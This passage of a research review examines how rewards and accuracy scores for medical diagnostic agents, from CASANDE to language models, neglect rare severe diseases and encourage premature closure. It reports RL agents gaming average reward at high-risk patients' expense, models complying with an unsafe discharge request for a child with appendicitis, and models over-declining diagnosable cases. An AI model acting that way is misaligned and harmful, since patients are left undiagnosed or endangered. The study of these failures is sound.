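If the dropped disease has a reference probability of 30 per cent, the cross-entropy rises by 0.81 and the total penalty can reach almost 1.9, more than the reward for two correct exclusions. CASANDE's rewards therefore strongly encourage it to keep likely severe diseases but only weakly encourage it to keep unlikely ones, because cross-entropy weights each disease by its reference probability. The rewards also treat every severe disease alike, unlike a threshold based on *B* and *C*.

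The penalty for dropping a severe disease also shrinks as the number of severe diseases in the patient's reference grows. Dropping one lowers the share by 0.5 if the reference has two, but by only 0.125 if it has eight. The agent is therefore penalized less for dropping a disease from the patient with eight, who could well be in more danger.

No term in the reward identifies the disease the patient has, and CASANDE isn't told which one it is when trained on differentials. Missing the woman's embolism would therefore carry the same penalty as dropping an equally probable severe disease that she did not have. This describes the agent's incentives, not how often it acts on them. In tests on simulated patients, CASANDE's final list included the true disease more than 99 per cent of the time, due in large part to a classifier trained to reproduce complete differentials.

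### How quickly severe diseases leave the list

Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained CASANDE with four weights on the severity reward, including zero. At higher weights, the agent dropped severe diseases from the differential sooner. Its score for handling them, which combines the share of relevant severe diseases kept with the share of irrelevant ones excluded, was 73.5 without the reward, 73.8 at a weight of 0.5, 74.1 at 0.75 and 73.9 at 1. The score for the whole differential also peaked at 0.75. They attribute the decline at a weight of 1 to the reward's focus on ruling diseases out, since it does nothing to keep relevant ones in. This explanation fits the arithmetic above.

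They also measured how the rule-out rate, the share of irrelevant severe diseases that an agent has excluded, changed during the interview. CASANDE began second-worst of the agents compared, more than 20 points behind the best, and ended second-best, less than 3 points behind. The researchers defend the slow start as caution, arguing that an agent with few findings should keep unlikely but severe diseases under consideration until it has evidence against them.

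That reasoning is medically sound, but it probably doesn't explain the curve, because raising the weight of the severity reward made exclusion faster. The training method is a simpler explanation. CASANDE's classifier learns only from complete interviews, because its developers feared that forcing it to predict the full differential from a few findings would confuse it. An agent like Yuan and Yu's trains its classifier after every answer. CASANDE may keep many diseases early on because it wasn't trained to give good probabilities at that stage. The study does not distinguish between the two explanations. If the interview runs to its end, the difference may not matter much to the patient, because the doctor sees the final list.

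The severity reward had a small effect. The score rose from 73.5 to 74.1, but this comparison uses one training run at each weight, and retraining the same agent gives slightly different results. Over three runs, the full agent averaged 73.9, with a 95 per cent interval of about a third of a point either way. Changing the weight or timing of the exploration and confirmation rewards also moved the score by up to a third of a point, again in single runs.

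Fansi Tchango and colleagues ran another set of experiments with different rewards switched off, repeating each one three times. None switched off the severity reward alone. The four versions with the severity reward scored between 73.9 and 74.2. The two without it scored 73.3 and 73.6, but they also lacked the exploration and confirmation rewards. The version without the classification reward, which is the only term that counts the relevant severe diseases an agent has kept, scored highest, but the differences are too small to say that removing it helped. The comparison may also mix two groups of patients, because the paper reports these as validation results, but its figures for the full agent are identical to its test results.

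An agent with none of the four added rewards still scored 73.6, while CASANDE trained to name a single disease scored below 11. Most of the agent's ability to handle severe diseases therefore came from learning the reference differentials. The experiments provide little evidence that the severity reward made the agent safer or did much harm. The reward's flaw could matter more if a developer gave the reward a larger weight or used it with a weaker classifier.

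### Stopping when uncertainty is low

Rewarding an agent for becoming certain can also encourage it to dismiss diseases. AARLC, the 2021 agent of Yuan and Yu, measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one disease has all the probability and highest when every disease is equally likely. AARLC stops asking questions and names the most probable disease when entropy falls below a threshold learned for that disease, or after 15 questions.

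The 58-year-old woman shows how this can go wrong. The entropy of her differential starts at 1.22, then falls to 0.94 when she reports a runny nose or sore throat and to 0.88 when she denies a fever. When she reports the sharp pain, it rises to 1.31 because embolism and pneumonia have become serious possibilities. With a threshold of 0.9, AARLC would have stopped before asking about the pain and named bronchitis. Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which disease they favour, so it is almost the same after her answer about her operation (0.87) as after her answer about fever, even though embolism now leads with 72 per cent.

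AARLC adjusts its stopping threshold for a disease only after diagnosing that disease correctly. Training then moves the threshold slightly towards the entropy at which the interview ended. If the agent mistakes an embolism for bronchitis, the mistake does not raise the certainty it needs to diagnose bronchitis again. The classifier and the policy do learn from the error, so the agent may still improve in other ways.

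On simulated patients with 200 possible diseases, AARLC asked fewer questions with learned thresholds but was less accurate. It asked about nine questions and was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with about eleven questions and 72 per cent when the threshold was fixed at 0.1 for every disease. On a different dataset, built from the medical website MedlinePlus, the learned thresholds did better than any fixed one that Yuan and Yu tried.

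AARLC gives a larger reward for a "no" than CASANDE does. Each question carries a penalty of 1, but a "no" adds 0.7 and a "yes" adds 1.7. The agent also receives 2.5 times the fall in entropy, measured as a fraction of the entropy at the start of the interview. In one interview that Yuan and Yu published, a "no" cut entropy from 1.34 to 0.41, which added about 1.1 to the reward. A rise in entropy leaves the reward unchanged. For the woman in the example, a "no" to the question about pain would have added about 0.2 through this term, while the "yes" that revealed the danger adds nothing.

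AARLC gives its agent a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one. The agent also earns at least 2.5 for the fall in entropy when it becomes completely certain of a disease. Even if the diagnosis is wrong, its total reward is at least 1.5 before penalties for asking questions.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues criticise AARLC for stopping whether or not its differential is correct. CASANDE instead has an exit action. At every turn of training, it learns to predict how well its differential would match the reference if it stopped there. It stops when that prediction is higher than its estimate for any further question. During training, this links stopping to correctness more closely than AARLC's threshold does. A real patient has no reference differential, so CASANDE depends on its own prediction. If it has learned that patients with a cough and a runny nose usually have harmless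 illnesses, it may predict a good result for one who has a clot.

### What language-model agents earn for a diagnosis

Since 2025, researchers have trained language-model agents with rewards that mostly measure whether the final diagnosis is correct. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained one such agent, LA-CDM, on hospital records of appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. LA-CDM receives a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one, whichever disease it misses. Its separate reward for accurate confidence does not distinguish between diseases either. The anaemia agent of Muyama and colleagues in 2024 also received the same penalty whichever disease it missed.

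Tests, by contrast, have individual prices. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took these from a Boston hospital's list and scaled them so that the cost of ordering every test equals the reward for a correct diagnosis. A CT scan listed at 1,306 dollars costs about 13 per cent of that reward, and an MRI scan at 4,866 dollars costs about 49 per cent. A CT scan therefore increases the agent's expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 13 percentage points, or somewhat less because a wrong diagnosis is also penalised. This threshold is the same whether the scan might reveal a mild illness or one about to become fatal.

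Adding test costs to the reward cut the average bill from $1,428 to $1,296 per patient, while average accuracy across the four diseases fell from 82.3 to 81.3 per cent. Accuracy fell from 82 to 75 per cent for diverticulitis but rose slightly for gallbladder inflammation and pancreatitis. The test set had only about 240 patients, so a few cases could explain these changes. The trained agent was right for 93 per cent of patients with appendicitis, the most common of the four diseases, and 74 per cent of those with pancreatitis. When a reward counts every patient equally, an agent gains most by diagnosing the most common disease correctly.

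Bani-Harouni and colleagues also show that raising a test's cost can sharply reduce how often an agent orders it. They raised the cost of a complete blood count far above that of any other test and retrained the agent, and the share of patients for whom it ordered the test fell from 19 per cent to 2.5 per cent. A large penalty for missing a particular disease might change the agent's behaviour just as sharply, but they did not try one.

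Other rewards depend on the wording of the diagnosis. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward with separate parts for diagnosis and treatment, useful questions, and following the structure of a consultation. The score for diagnosis is a word-level F1, which measures the overlap between the words in the agent's answer and those in the correct one. If the correct answer is "acute pulmonary embolism", an agent that says "acute bronchitis" scores 0.4 for the shared word "acute", while one that says "blood clot in the lung", which describes the same disease as the correct answer, scores zero.

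*Doctor-R1* (2025) comes closer to a safety reward. Its agent receives feedback after every turn on qualities such as clarity, empathy and humility, with a "safety-first" scheme of penalties for critical failures. The final diagnosis scores 1 if correct, 0 if incorrect and 0.5 if partly correct, for instance when the right disease is in the differential but not at the top. The half mark gives the agent some reason to list an embolism that it rates less likely than bronchitis. But the agent gets the same half mark for listing a harmless illness second when that is the correct diagnosis, so the diagnosis score gives the embolism no extra weight.

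### When the reward does depend on severity

Murphy and Saenz (2026) did make the penalty depend on how ill the patient was. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, they trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, on three simulated tasks: assessing chest or abdominal pain, reviewing requests for repeat medication, and choosing a dose of a blood thinner. Each patient has a hidden level of risk, and the agent's reward is the value of its final action for a patient at that level, minus 0.03 per question. Because they built the simulator, they could calculate the best possible way to question each patient.

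In one case of abdominal pain, the patient is at high risk and needs emergency treatment. The best policy asks four questions and then orders emergency treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. Each question lowers the reward by 0.03, so without that deduction emergency treatment earns 0.95 and admission earns 0.20. The difference of 0.75 equals the deduction for 25 questions.

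Training still made the agent worse with high-risk patients. Its average reward for them fell from 0.160 to 0.098, while its average across all patients with chest or abdominal pain rose from 0.251 to 0.285. After training, the agent asked 1.8 questions per patient, down from 2.5, although the best policy would ask almost four.

Only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk patients, which helps to explain the result. If an agent loses 0.75 on both, its average reward falls by only 0.025, whereas asking every patient one more question would lower it by 0.03. An ideal agent would save its extra questions for patients whose first answers were worrying. An agent that learns a cruder habit, such as stopping one question earlier, can raise its average while failing the patients who most need care. To prevent this, a severity penalty must be large enough to offset the rarity of the disease.

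The size of the decline is very uncertain because there were only two high-risk patients, and Murphy and Saenz present it as an illustration. They also designed the task so that a middling action would do well enough for most patients. But a similar decline occurred when agents reviewed requests for repeat medication, where 7 of the 60 test patients were at high risk. For this task, they first trained the model on good example interviews and then applied reinforcement learning. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, while the average number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3 and the average reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

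In the blood-thinner task, the agent also learned to ask fewer questions, but its reward for patients at high risk of a clot rose because it learned to treat aggressively on little information, which suits those patients. An agent's shortcut may therefore help or harm the sickest patients, depending on which action scores well for everyone else.

Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's level of risk. For patients with pain, the average for high-risk cases returned to 0.157, about where it had been before training, and the overall average rose to 0.313. The agent still asked only roughly two questions. In the blood-thinner task, the same reward at the same strength made it ask too many. Rewarding certainty seems to have helped with the pain patients, unlike in the example of the woman with an embolism, perhaps because the uncertainty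 was about the patient's danger rather than the name of the disease.

The training method can also weaken the effect of a severity penalty. Murphy and Saenz used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as did Bani-Harouni and colleagues. In GRPO, the model attempts the same case several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt misses the disease in the same way, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the case, however large the penalty. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, so multiplying the penalty for a miss by ten has no effect if the attempts differ only in whether they catch the disease. A larger penalty has an effect only when something else also varies the scores, such as the number of questions.

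In a related test, Murphy and Saenz applied reinforcement learning to a model whose training examples had included too few high-risk patients. The model could still occasionally choose the right action for these patients, so reinforcement learning had some right choices to reward, but further training did not reliably fix the model's poor performance on them.

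## Stopping too soon and dropping a disease too soon

Rewarding an agent for short interviews and early exclusion of diseases encourages premature closure, which means settling on a conclusion before gathering enough information. The term comes from research on doctors' mistakes. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) cites several medical papers on it, including a 2011 report on its role in a case of aortic dissection.

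In a 2009 model of diagnosis, the physician Pat Croskerry described how such errors arise. A doctor first recognises a familiar pattern quickly and with little effort, then has to notice when that impression is not enough and deliberately test alternatives. Novices often fail to make this switch. They may hold on to a first impression despite contrary findings (anchoring), or stop searching once they have one plausible explanation.

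### Three failures in one conversation

An agent can close a diagnosis too early in three ways, and each can leave the same disease off its final list. The invented case of the 58-year-old woman with a cough and a blood clot in the lung can illustrate all three.

The agent may stop before asking the deciding question. In her case, it would end the interview before asking about pain or a recent operation.

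The agent may also drop the disease early and keep asking questions. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, it would drop the embolism after her first answer, about a runny nose or sore throat. It might then ask about wheezing, allergies and the colour of her phlegm, which would help tell bronchitis, asthma and pneumonia apart. It could ask twenty such questions without asking about the operation, so a long interview is not necessarily thorough.

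Finally, the agent may fail to restore a disease it has dropped. Suppose it has set the probability of embolism to zero but still asks about surgery, because pneumonia is also a risk after an operation. Under Bayes' rule, that probability stays at zero whatever the patient answers. After the same five answers as before, the agent would put pneumonia at 46 per cent and bronchitis at 41 per cent. An agent that had kept embolism at 3 per cent would put embolism at 63 per cent after those answers.

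An agent that stops too soon needs a better rule for when to stop, while one that drops diseases too soon needs to keep asking about unlikely but severe diseases. A dropped disease is easiest to restore in an agent like CASANDE, which is slow to exclude severe diseases and recalculates every probability from all the findings after each answer. A language model has no such built-in calculation and generates each step from the conversation so far, including its own earlier diagnosis.

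### Thirty-two models and twenty blood-cancer cases

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 language models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 cases of blood cancers and related disorders. A haematologist invented the cases so that the models could not have seen them in training, and seven other specialists reviewed them. Each case has three rounds: a first visit with basic tests, a hospital stay with scans and biopsies, and a final stage with genetic results. At each turn the model either requests one item or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Five copies of a smaller language model mark the answers and give half credit for partly correct ones.

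Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 68 per cent across the three parts of the answer, compared with an average of 56 per cent. Every model scored lowest on the alternative diagnoses, with an average of 44 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the diagnosis itself. A severe but less likely disease should appear among the alternatives, although they are also the hardest part to mark objectively.

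The models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26 per cent in the last. In that round they typically asked for one or two items before answering, and did not read genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This does not prove that asking more would have helped, because a model that knows more medicine may also know better what to ask for. Zhipu AI's GLM 4.7 made more requests per round than Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average of 5.6 against 4.3, but came twenty-fifth while Sonnet came fourth.

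Published excerpts from the models' reasoning show how individual errors happened. One patient was a 78-year-old man with fever, cough, breathlessness and growing fatigue. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any tests, and so missed his acute leukaemia. A blood count would have revealed it, and 22 other models gave the right diagnosis at this stage. Kimi's draft plan did list a blood count among the next tests, so in a real hospital the result would probably have exposed the mistake.

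OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B stopped too early in the case of a 32-year-old woman with lymphoma. Its reasoning included the fact that a genetic test could reveal an aggressive form that needs stronger chemotherapy, but it did not order the test. Without a result, it defaulted to the ordinary form and chose a treatment too weak for the disease she had.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B correctly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia in the 78-year-old man in the first round. In the second, it relied on one cell marker that seemed to fit a rare subtype and disregarded two that were evidence against that subtype. By the last round, it had changed its diagnosis to a different bone-marrow disease.

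Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not return to a disease that it had listed at the start. It ranked lymphoma sixth among seven possible explanations for a dark lump on a 70-year-old man's ankle. Later information showed that he had low blood counts and was taking drugs that doctors often give after chemotherapy or a transplant. Both findings pointed to the correct diagnosis, a returning blood cancer. The model treated them as signs of HIV and diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same wrong diagnosis but recommended a biopsy, which would have tested the diagnosis.

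### How much the models failed to correct

Braitsch and colleagues compared each model's first diagnosis of a patient with its last. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66 per cent) were still not fully right by the third round. Of 307 correct first diagnoses, 156 (51 per cent) were no longer fully right, and the other 49 per cent stayed correct. The researchers write that errors persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct diagnoses, but their figures of 66 and 49 per cent give a ratio of only 1.3.

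Much of the apparent deterioration was a loss of precision. A diagnosis of "acute leukaemia" could earn full marks in the first round, but the last round required details such as the genetic subtype, the risk group and whether the disease had returned. Most models whose scores fell still named the right disease but left out some of these details. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17 per cent in the first round to 12 per cent in the last. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its faulty first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

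An answer marked partly correct can still omit a severe disease. In OncoRounds, the reference diagnosis for a 35-year-old man includes a pulmonary embolism as well as leukaemia. Of the three models whose diagnoses for him are printed in the paper, two omit the embolism in both the first and last rounds. The automated judge marked their first answers correct and their last ones partly correct. The models may have mentioned the embolism elsewhere, such as in the treatment plan, but its omission from the diagnosis barely affected the diagnosis score.

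A separate review of the reasoning found errors in 89 of 1,008 passages. It rated ten errors as severe and none as critical (likely to harm a patient directly). This is only partly reassuring. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 passages. The review also excluded incomplete investigations, missed key findings and wrong diagnoses, because other parts of the study covered them. It judged each passage on the information the model had at the time, so sound reasoning from too few findings could pass.

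Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models. The paper's abstract is inconsistent with this result because it describes the scores as "decorrelated from accuracy". The abstract seems to be referring to a different finding, that 91 per cent of the passages met the standard for high-quality reasoning while average accuracy was only 56 per cent. A doctor therefore cannot conclude from a well-argued explanation that the model asked enough questions.

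Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the top score of 68 per cent reflects a barrier that larger models alone are unlikely to overcome. That is hard to judge from this test, because newer models generally did better and the newest dated from February 2026.

### Answering when no answer is right

Handler and colleagues define premature closure more broadly, as giving any answer when it would have been safer to ask for more information, decline, send the patient to urgent care or refuse the request.

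In their first experiment, they deleted the correct option from 495 medical exam questions and mixed these with a similar number of intact ones. Five models could choose an option or decline to answer. When the correct option was missing, the models chose a wrong one about 70 per cent of the time, from roughly 54 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent with a fixed list of diseases also lacks the correct option when a patient has a disease that isn't on the list, and some agents, such as CASANDE, cannot answer "none of these".

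The second experiment used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Some questions left out necessary details. On these, the models settled on an answer too early in an average of 19 per cent of cases when the question contained signs of an emergency and 81 per cent when it seemed low-risk.

Part of that gap comes from the marking. A model passed an urgent question if it sent the person to appropriate care, even without asking anything, but it had to seek clarification to pass a seemingly low-risk one. The low-risk result still matters because some severe diseases begin with ordinary symptoms. The 58-year-old woman's cough and runny nose would not have looked like an emergency, and the signs of danger appeared only when the agent asked about them. Handler and colleagues do not report how many of their low-risk questions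 concealed a severe disease.

The study also tested a safety prompt, a short instruction added before each question. For the exam questions, the instruction was to decline unless highly confident in one option. Wrong choices fell from about 70 to 48 per cent, and four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Wrong choices fell most for xAI's Grok 3, from 75 to 29 per cent on one of the two exams, but it also lost more accuracy. In the health conversations, the instruction was to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to admit when information was lacking. This cut premature closure by only four to eight percentage points. When the models already had enough information, the prompt did not make them ask needless questions or send more people to urgent care.

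Some models had enough evidence but followed a dangerous instruction anyway, which is a different fault from closing a diagnosis too soon. In one of 191 questions that doctors designed to provoke unsafe answers, a 5-year-old had three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, a fever and several classic signs of appendicitis. The user asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, with and without the safety prompt, and sometimes named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis in the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

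Across all 191 questions, the models gave inappropriate answers 78 per cent of the time, and with the safety prompt the rates still ranged from 51 to 82 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on these questions but the highest on the exams, so the experiments probably do not measure a single ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the answers for the main results on the health conversations and provocative questions. It was also one of the five models tested and had the lowest rate of premature closure on HealthBench, although a second AI judge largely agreed with its verdicts.

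### Diagnosing before the evidence is sufficient

Unlike the previous two studies, *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) marked the point in each case at which a doctor would have had enough information. It used Safe-Psych, a set of 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, and divided each note into up to five sections: current symptoms, psychiatric history, a psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant illnesses. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. The models saw one section at a time. If a model asked for more information, it received the next section, and if it gave a diagnosis, the case ended.

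Without instructions about uncertainty, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses too early. At the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral-3.1-24B asked for more information in over half of the cases where they should have, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. This is partly because the prompt called for a diagnosis at every step, though it also mentioned that more information might follow.

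Presacan and colleagues found that premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time, both for exact diagnoses and for broad groups of disorders. This comparison alone does not show that waiting improves accuracy, since premature and on-time diagnoses may come from different patients or from models of different ability. But the same models were also clearly less accurate when they saw the note in stages than when they saw it all at once, which supports the view that early commitment does harm. A model that diagnoses from the symptoms alone could also miss a physical cause, since it never reads the last section of the note, which may mention a stroke or epilepsy that affects the patient's mental state.

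Instructions to hold back made the models wait longer but often fail to diagnose patients whose notes contained enough information. The same trade-off appeared when the models read complete notes and could decline to diagnose. The table gives average percentages over five runs from Presacan and colleagues.

| Model | Diagnosed when information was insufficient | Declined when information was sufficient |
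|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B | 92 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69 | 21 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24 | 58 |

Mistral-3.1-24B declined to diagnose more than half of the patients it could have diagnosed, although it looks safest in the first column. Med42-v2-8B, a model specialised in medicine, hardly ever declined. Telling a model to be careful can make it answer less often without making it better at recognising which cases lack information.

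The figures for insufficient notes are less stable because the two psychiatrists agreed that information was lacking in only about 9 per cent of cases. They also read the whole note before deciding when a diagnosis became possible, and this hindsight may have led them to set the point too early. The models could therefore be more premature than the results suggest.

### The price of asking more

More questions and tests cost money, delay treatment and cause false alarms. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark of Nori and colleagues estimates the monetary cost of diagnosis on 304 difficult published cases. It uses an American health system's prices for tests and counts $300 for each visit, however many questions the agent asks.

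| Who diagnosed | Correct (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors (56 cases) | 20 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 82 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 86 | $7,184 |

Among models working alone, the more accurate ones tended to spend more. Nori and colleagues call the weaker models' low bills a false economy, because they considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or ruled out the others. The 21 doctors scored low partly because the cases are exceptionally hard and the rules barred them from looking anything up.

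Better choices can reduce that cost. MAI-DxO, the system in which one model plays five doctors, used OpenAI's o3 in these results. With a budget, it matched the accuracy of o3 alone for less than a third of the price. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

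The panel's roles address some forms of premature closure. The imaginary doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis also proposes tests that could disprove it. Another chooses the tests that best distinguish between the leading diseases, up to three per round, and a third checks the panel's work for consistency. When Nori and colleagues read cases where the panel and o3 disagreed, they found the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 seemed to stay with its first impression.

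The panel's ranked list may create a new risk because it includes only the three most likely diseases, regardless of severity. The 58-year-old woman's embolism ranked fourth until she reported a sharp pain, so it would have been missing from the list when the panel chose its first questions. The doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis might still have raised it.

The benchmark cannot settle the objection about false alarms, because every patient in it is ill. Suppose that 1,000 people consult an agent about a cough and ten have an embolism. An extra question leads to scans for three of the ten and for 50 of the other 990. About 6 per cent of those scanned have an embolism, well above the thresholds of 0.45 to 2.2 per cent calculated earlier. If the question led to scans for 300 of the 990 instead, the figure would be 1 per cent, and the scans might do more harm than good. A test that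 leaves out the 990 cannot distinguish these two cases.

### What carries over to trained diagnostic agents

None of these four studies trained its models to question patients. Most of the models are general-purpose, and the few medical ones specialise in medical knowledge rather than interviewing. The error rates therefore describe models a developer might start from, and training could raise or lower those rates. For example, reinforcement learning made Murphy and Saenz's agent stop sooner when patients were in pain.

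The rates are also weak evidence about older agents such as CASANDE, which are not language models, but the same testing methods apply to them. A developer can reveal findings one at a time, as Safe-Psych does, and record the agent's differential after every answer. For each missed severe disease, that record would show whether the agent stopped before the deciding question, dropped the disease while still asking questions, or received the deciding finding but did not restore the disease to the differential. A safety prompt would not work on an agent that does not read instructions, so its developer would have to change the reward, the exit rule or the cut-off instead.

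## What accuracy scores count and what they leave out

Developers usually publish an accuracy score on held-back cases, and a reader may take a high score as a sign that the agent is safe. The argument from the score to that conclusion needs five premises:

1. The score counts the errors that matter.
2. The test patients resemble real ones.
3. The reference answers are right.
4. People answer the agent's questions as the simulated patients did.
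5. Someone acts properly on the result.

The argument fails if any premise is false. Premises 2 to 5 need evidence from outside the test. Premise 1 depends only on how each score works, and it is false for the most common scores.

### A score of 99.5 per cent with 40 missed patients

Suppose that 10,000 patients consult an agent and 100 of them have a particular severe disease. The agent misses the disease in 40 of the 100 and correctly diagnoses 99.9 per cent of the other 9,900 patients. It has diagnosed about 9,950 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 99.5 per cent. An agent that missed all 100 cases but did equally well on the other patients would still score 98.9 per cent.

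In general, if a share π of patients have the disease, the agent misses a share *m* of them, and it is right about a share *a* of everyone else, its accuracy is

π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*a*.

When π is 1 per cent, an agent that misses every severe case scores only one percentage point lower than an equally good agent that catches them all. A small change in how well the agent recognises colds can outweigh that difference. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an agent on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the severe disease. The first version catches all 100 and is right about 98 per cent of the other patients, so it scores 98.0 per cent. The second misses all 100 but is right about 99.9 per cent of the others, so it scores 98.9 per cent. A developer who goes by validation accuracy would choose the second version.

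### Scores for a list of diseases

An agent that gives a differential needs other scores, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues used several to evaluate CASANDE. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of patients whose true disease the agent ranks first. *Inclusion of the true disease* is the share of patients whose true disease appears anywhere on the final list after the 1 per cent cut-off.

*Differential F1* compares the agent's whole list with the reference differential. Recall is the share of the reference diseases that the agent lists, and precision is the share of the diseases it lists that are in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over patients.

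These scores can differ widely for the 79-year-old DDXPlus patient with a collapsed lung. Her reference differential contains seven diseases, including a possible heart attack and acid reflux, with the collapsed lung last. The table gives the scores for four lists that an agent might produce for her.

| Agent's list | True disease first? | True disease on the list? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung only | yes | yes | 0.25 |
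| Exact copy of the reference | no | yes | 1.00 |
| Reference without acid reflux | no | yes | 0.92 |
| Reference without collapsed lung | no | no | 0.92 |

A list of diagnoses can get full marks for top-1 accuracy even if it omits a possible heart attack. F1 falls by the same 0.08 whether the agent omits acid reflux or the collapsed lung, because the score doesn't depend on how severe a disease is or whether the patient has it.

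F1 also penalises caution. If the reference contains one disease and the agent lists it alongside two unlikely but severe ones, precision falls to a third and F1 to 0.5. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of score affected how language models ranked on real emergency records. The models listed diagnoses from the information available at admission, without questioning anyone. A small model trained on such records had the highest F1, 0.51, 0.11 above the best model without that training. But when the score counted only how many of the recorded diagnoses appeared among a fixed number of guesses, the large general models led if many guesses were allowed. On time-critical conditions, no system matched a clinician's balance between catching diagnoses and avoiding false ones.

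CASANDE's score for handling severe diseases, DSHM, is the harmonic mean of two rates, averaged over patients. The *rule-in rate* is the share of severe diseases in the reference differential that the agent keeps on its list. The *rule-out rate* is the share of severe diseases outside the reference differential that the agent leaves off its list.

Suppose two agents can each name the same ten severe diseases, two of which are in a patient's reference differential. Agent X keeps one of the two and excludes all eight others. Its rates are 0.5 and 1, so its score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Agent Y keeps both and excludes only four of the eight. Its rates are 1 and 0.5, so it also scores 0.67. But Agent X has dropped a severe disease that belongs in the differential, while Agent Y has only given the doctor four extra diseases to consider, which wastes time and may lead to needless tests.

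The equal scores imply that these two faults are equally bad. A developer who disagrees can weight the rates differently. If the rule-in rate counted nine times as much as the rule-out rate, Agent X would score 0.53 and Agent Y 0.91.

DSHM also gives an agent full credit for excluding a disease it never asked about. Fansi Tchango and colleagues report how many of a patient's positive findings each agent uncovers, but they leave the value of negative findings to future work. So none of their scores measures whether the agent asked the question whose negative answer would justify excluding a disease.

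### How CASANDE and older agents scored

The table gives the final 2022 results on simulated test patients, as percentages. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained each agent except BED twice, once to reproduce the differential diagnosis and once to name a single disease. BASD is their own baseline, which learns from example interviews. BED is Guan and Baral's method, which needs no training.

| Agent | Target | Top-1 accuracy | True disease included | Differential F1 | DSHM |
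|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASANDE | differential | 69.7 | 99.77 | 94.2 | 73.9 |
| Diaformer | differential | 73.6 | 99.01 | 83.3 | 69.3 |
| AARLC | differential | 75.4 | 99.92 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| BASD | differential | 67.7 | 99.30 | 83.7 | 65.1 |
| CASANDE | one disease | 98.8 | 99.46 | 30.8 | 10.6 |
| Diaformer | one disease | 91.8 | 96.28 | 30.4 | 19.9 |
| AARLC | one disease | 99.2 | 99.97 | 31.3 | 11.0 |
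| BASD | one disease | 97.2 | 98.82 | 31.3 | 10.8 |
| BED | one disease | 99.5 | 99.76 | 31.0 | 10.8 |

These results are too old to measure what diagnostic agents can do now, but they show how much the assessment of an agent can depend on which score is used. When trained to predict a single disease, CASANDE, AARLC and BED each reached about 99 per cent top-1 accuracy, with a DSHM near 11 per cent. When trained on differentials, CASANDE reached only 69.7 per cent top-1 accuracy, but its DSHM was 73.9 per cent.

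CASANDE's lower accuracy is not a defect, because an agent that copied every reference differential in DDXPlus perfectly would score about the same. The true disease comes first in those differentials for just over 70 per cent of patients.

The DSHM of 11 per cent comes from very short lists. When Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained AARLC to name one disease, its lists included 22 per cent of the reference diseases, and 99 per cent of the diseases it listed were in the reference. An agent would get similar figures if it listed one disease where the reference lists four or five. If that disease is not severe but the reference includes one that is, the rule-in rate and the DSHM for that patient are both zero.

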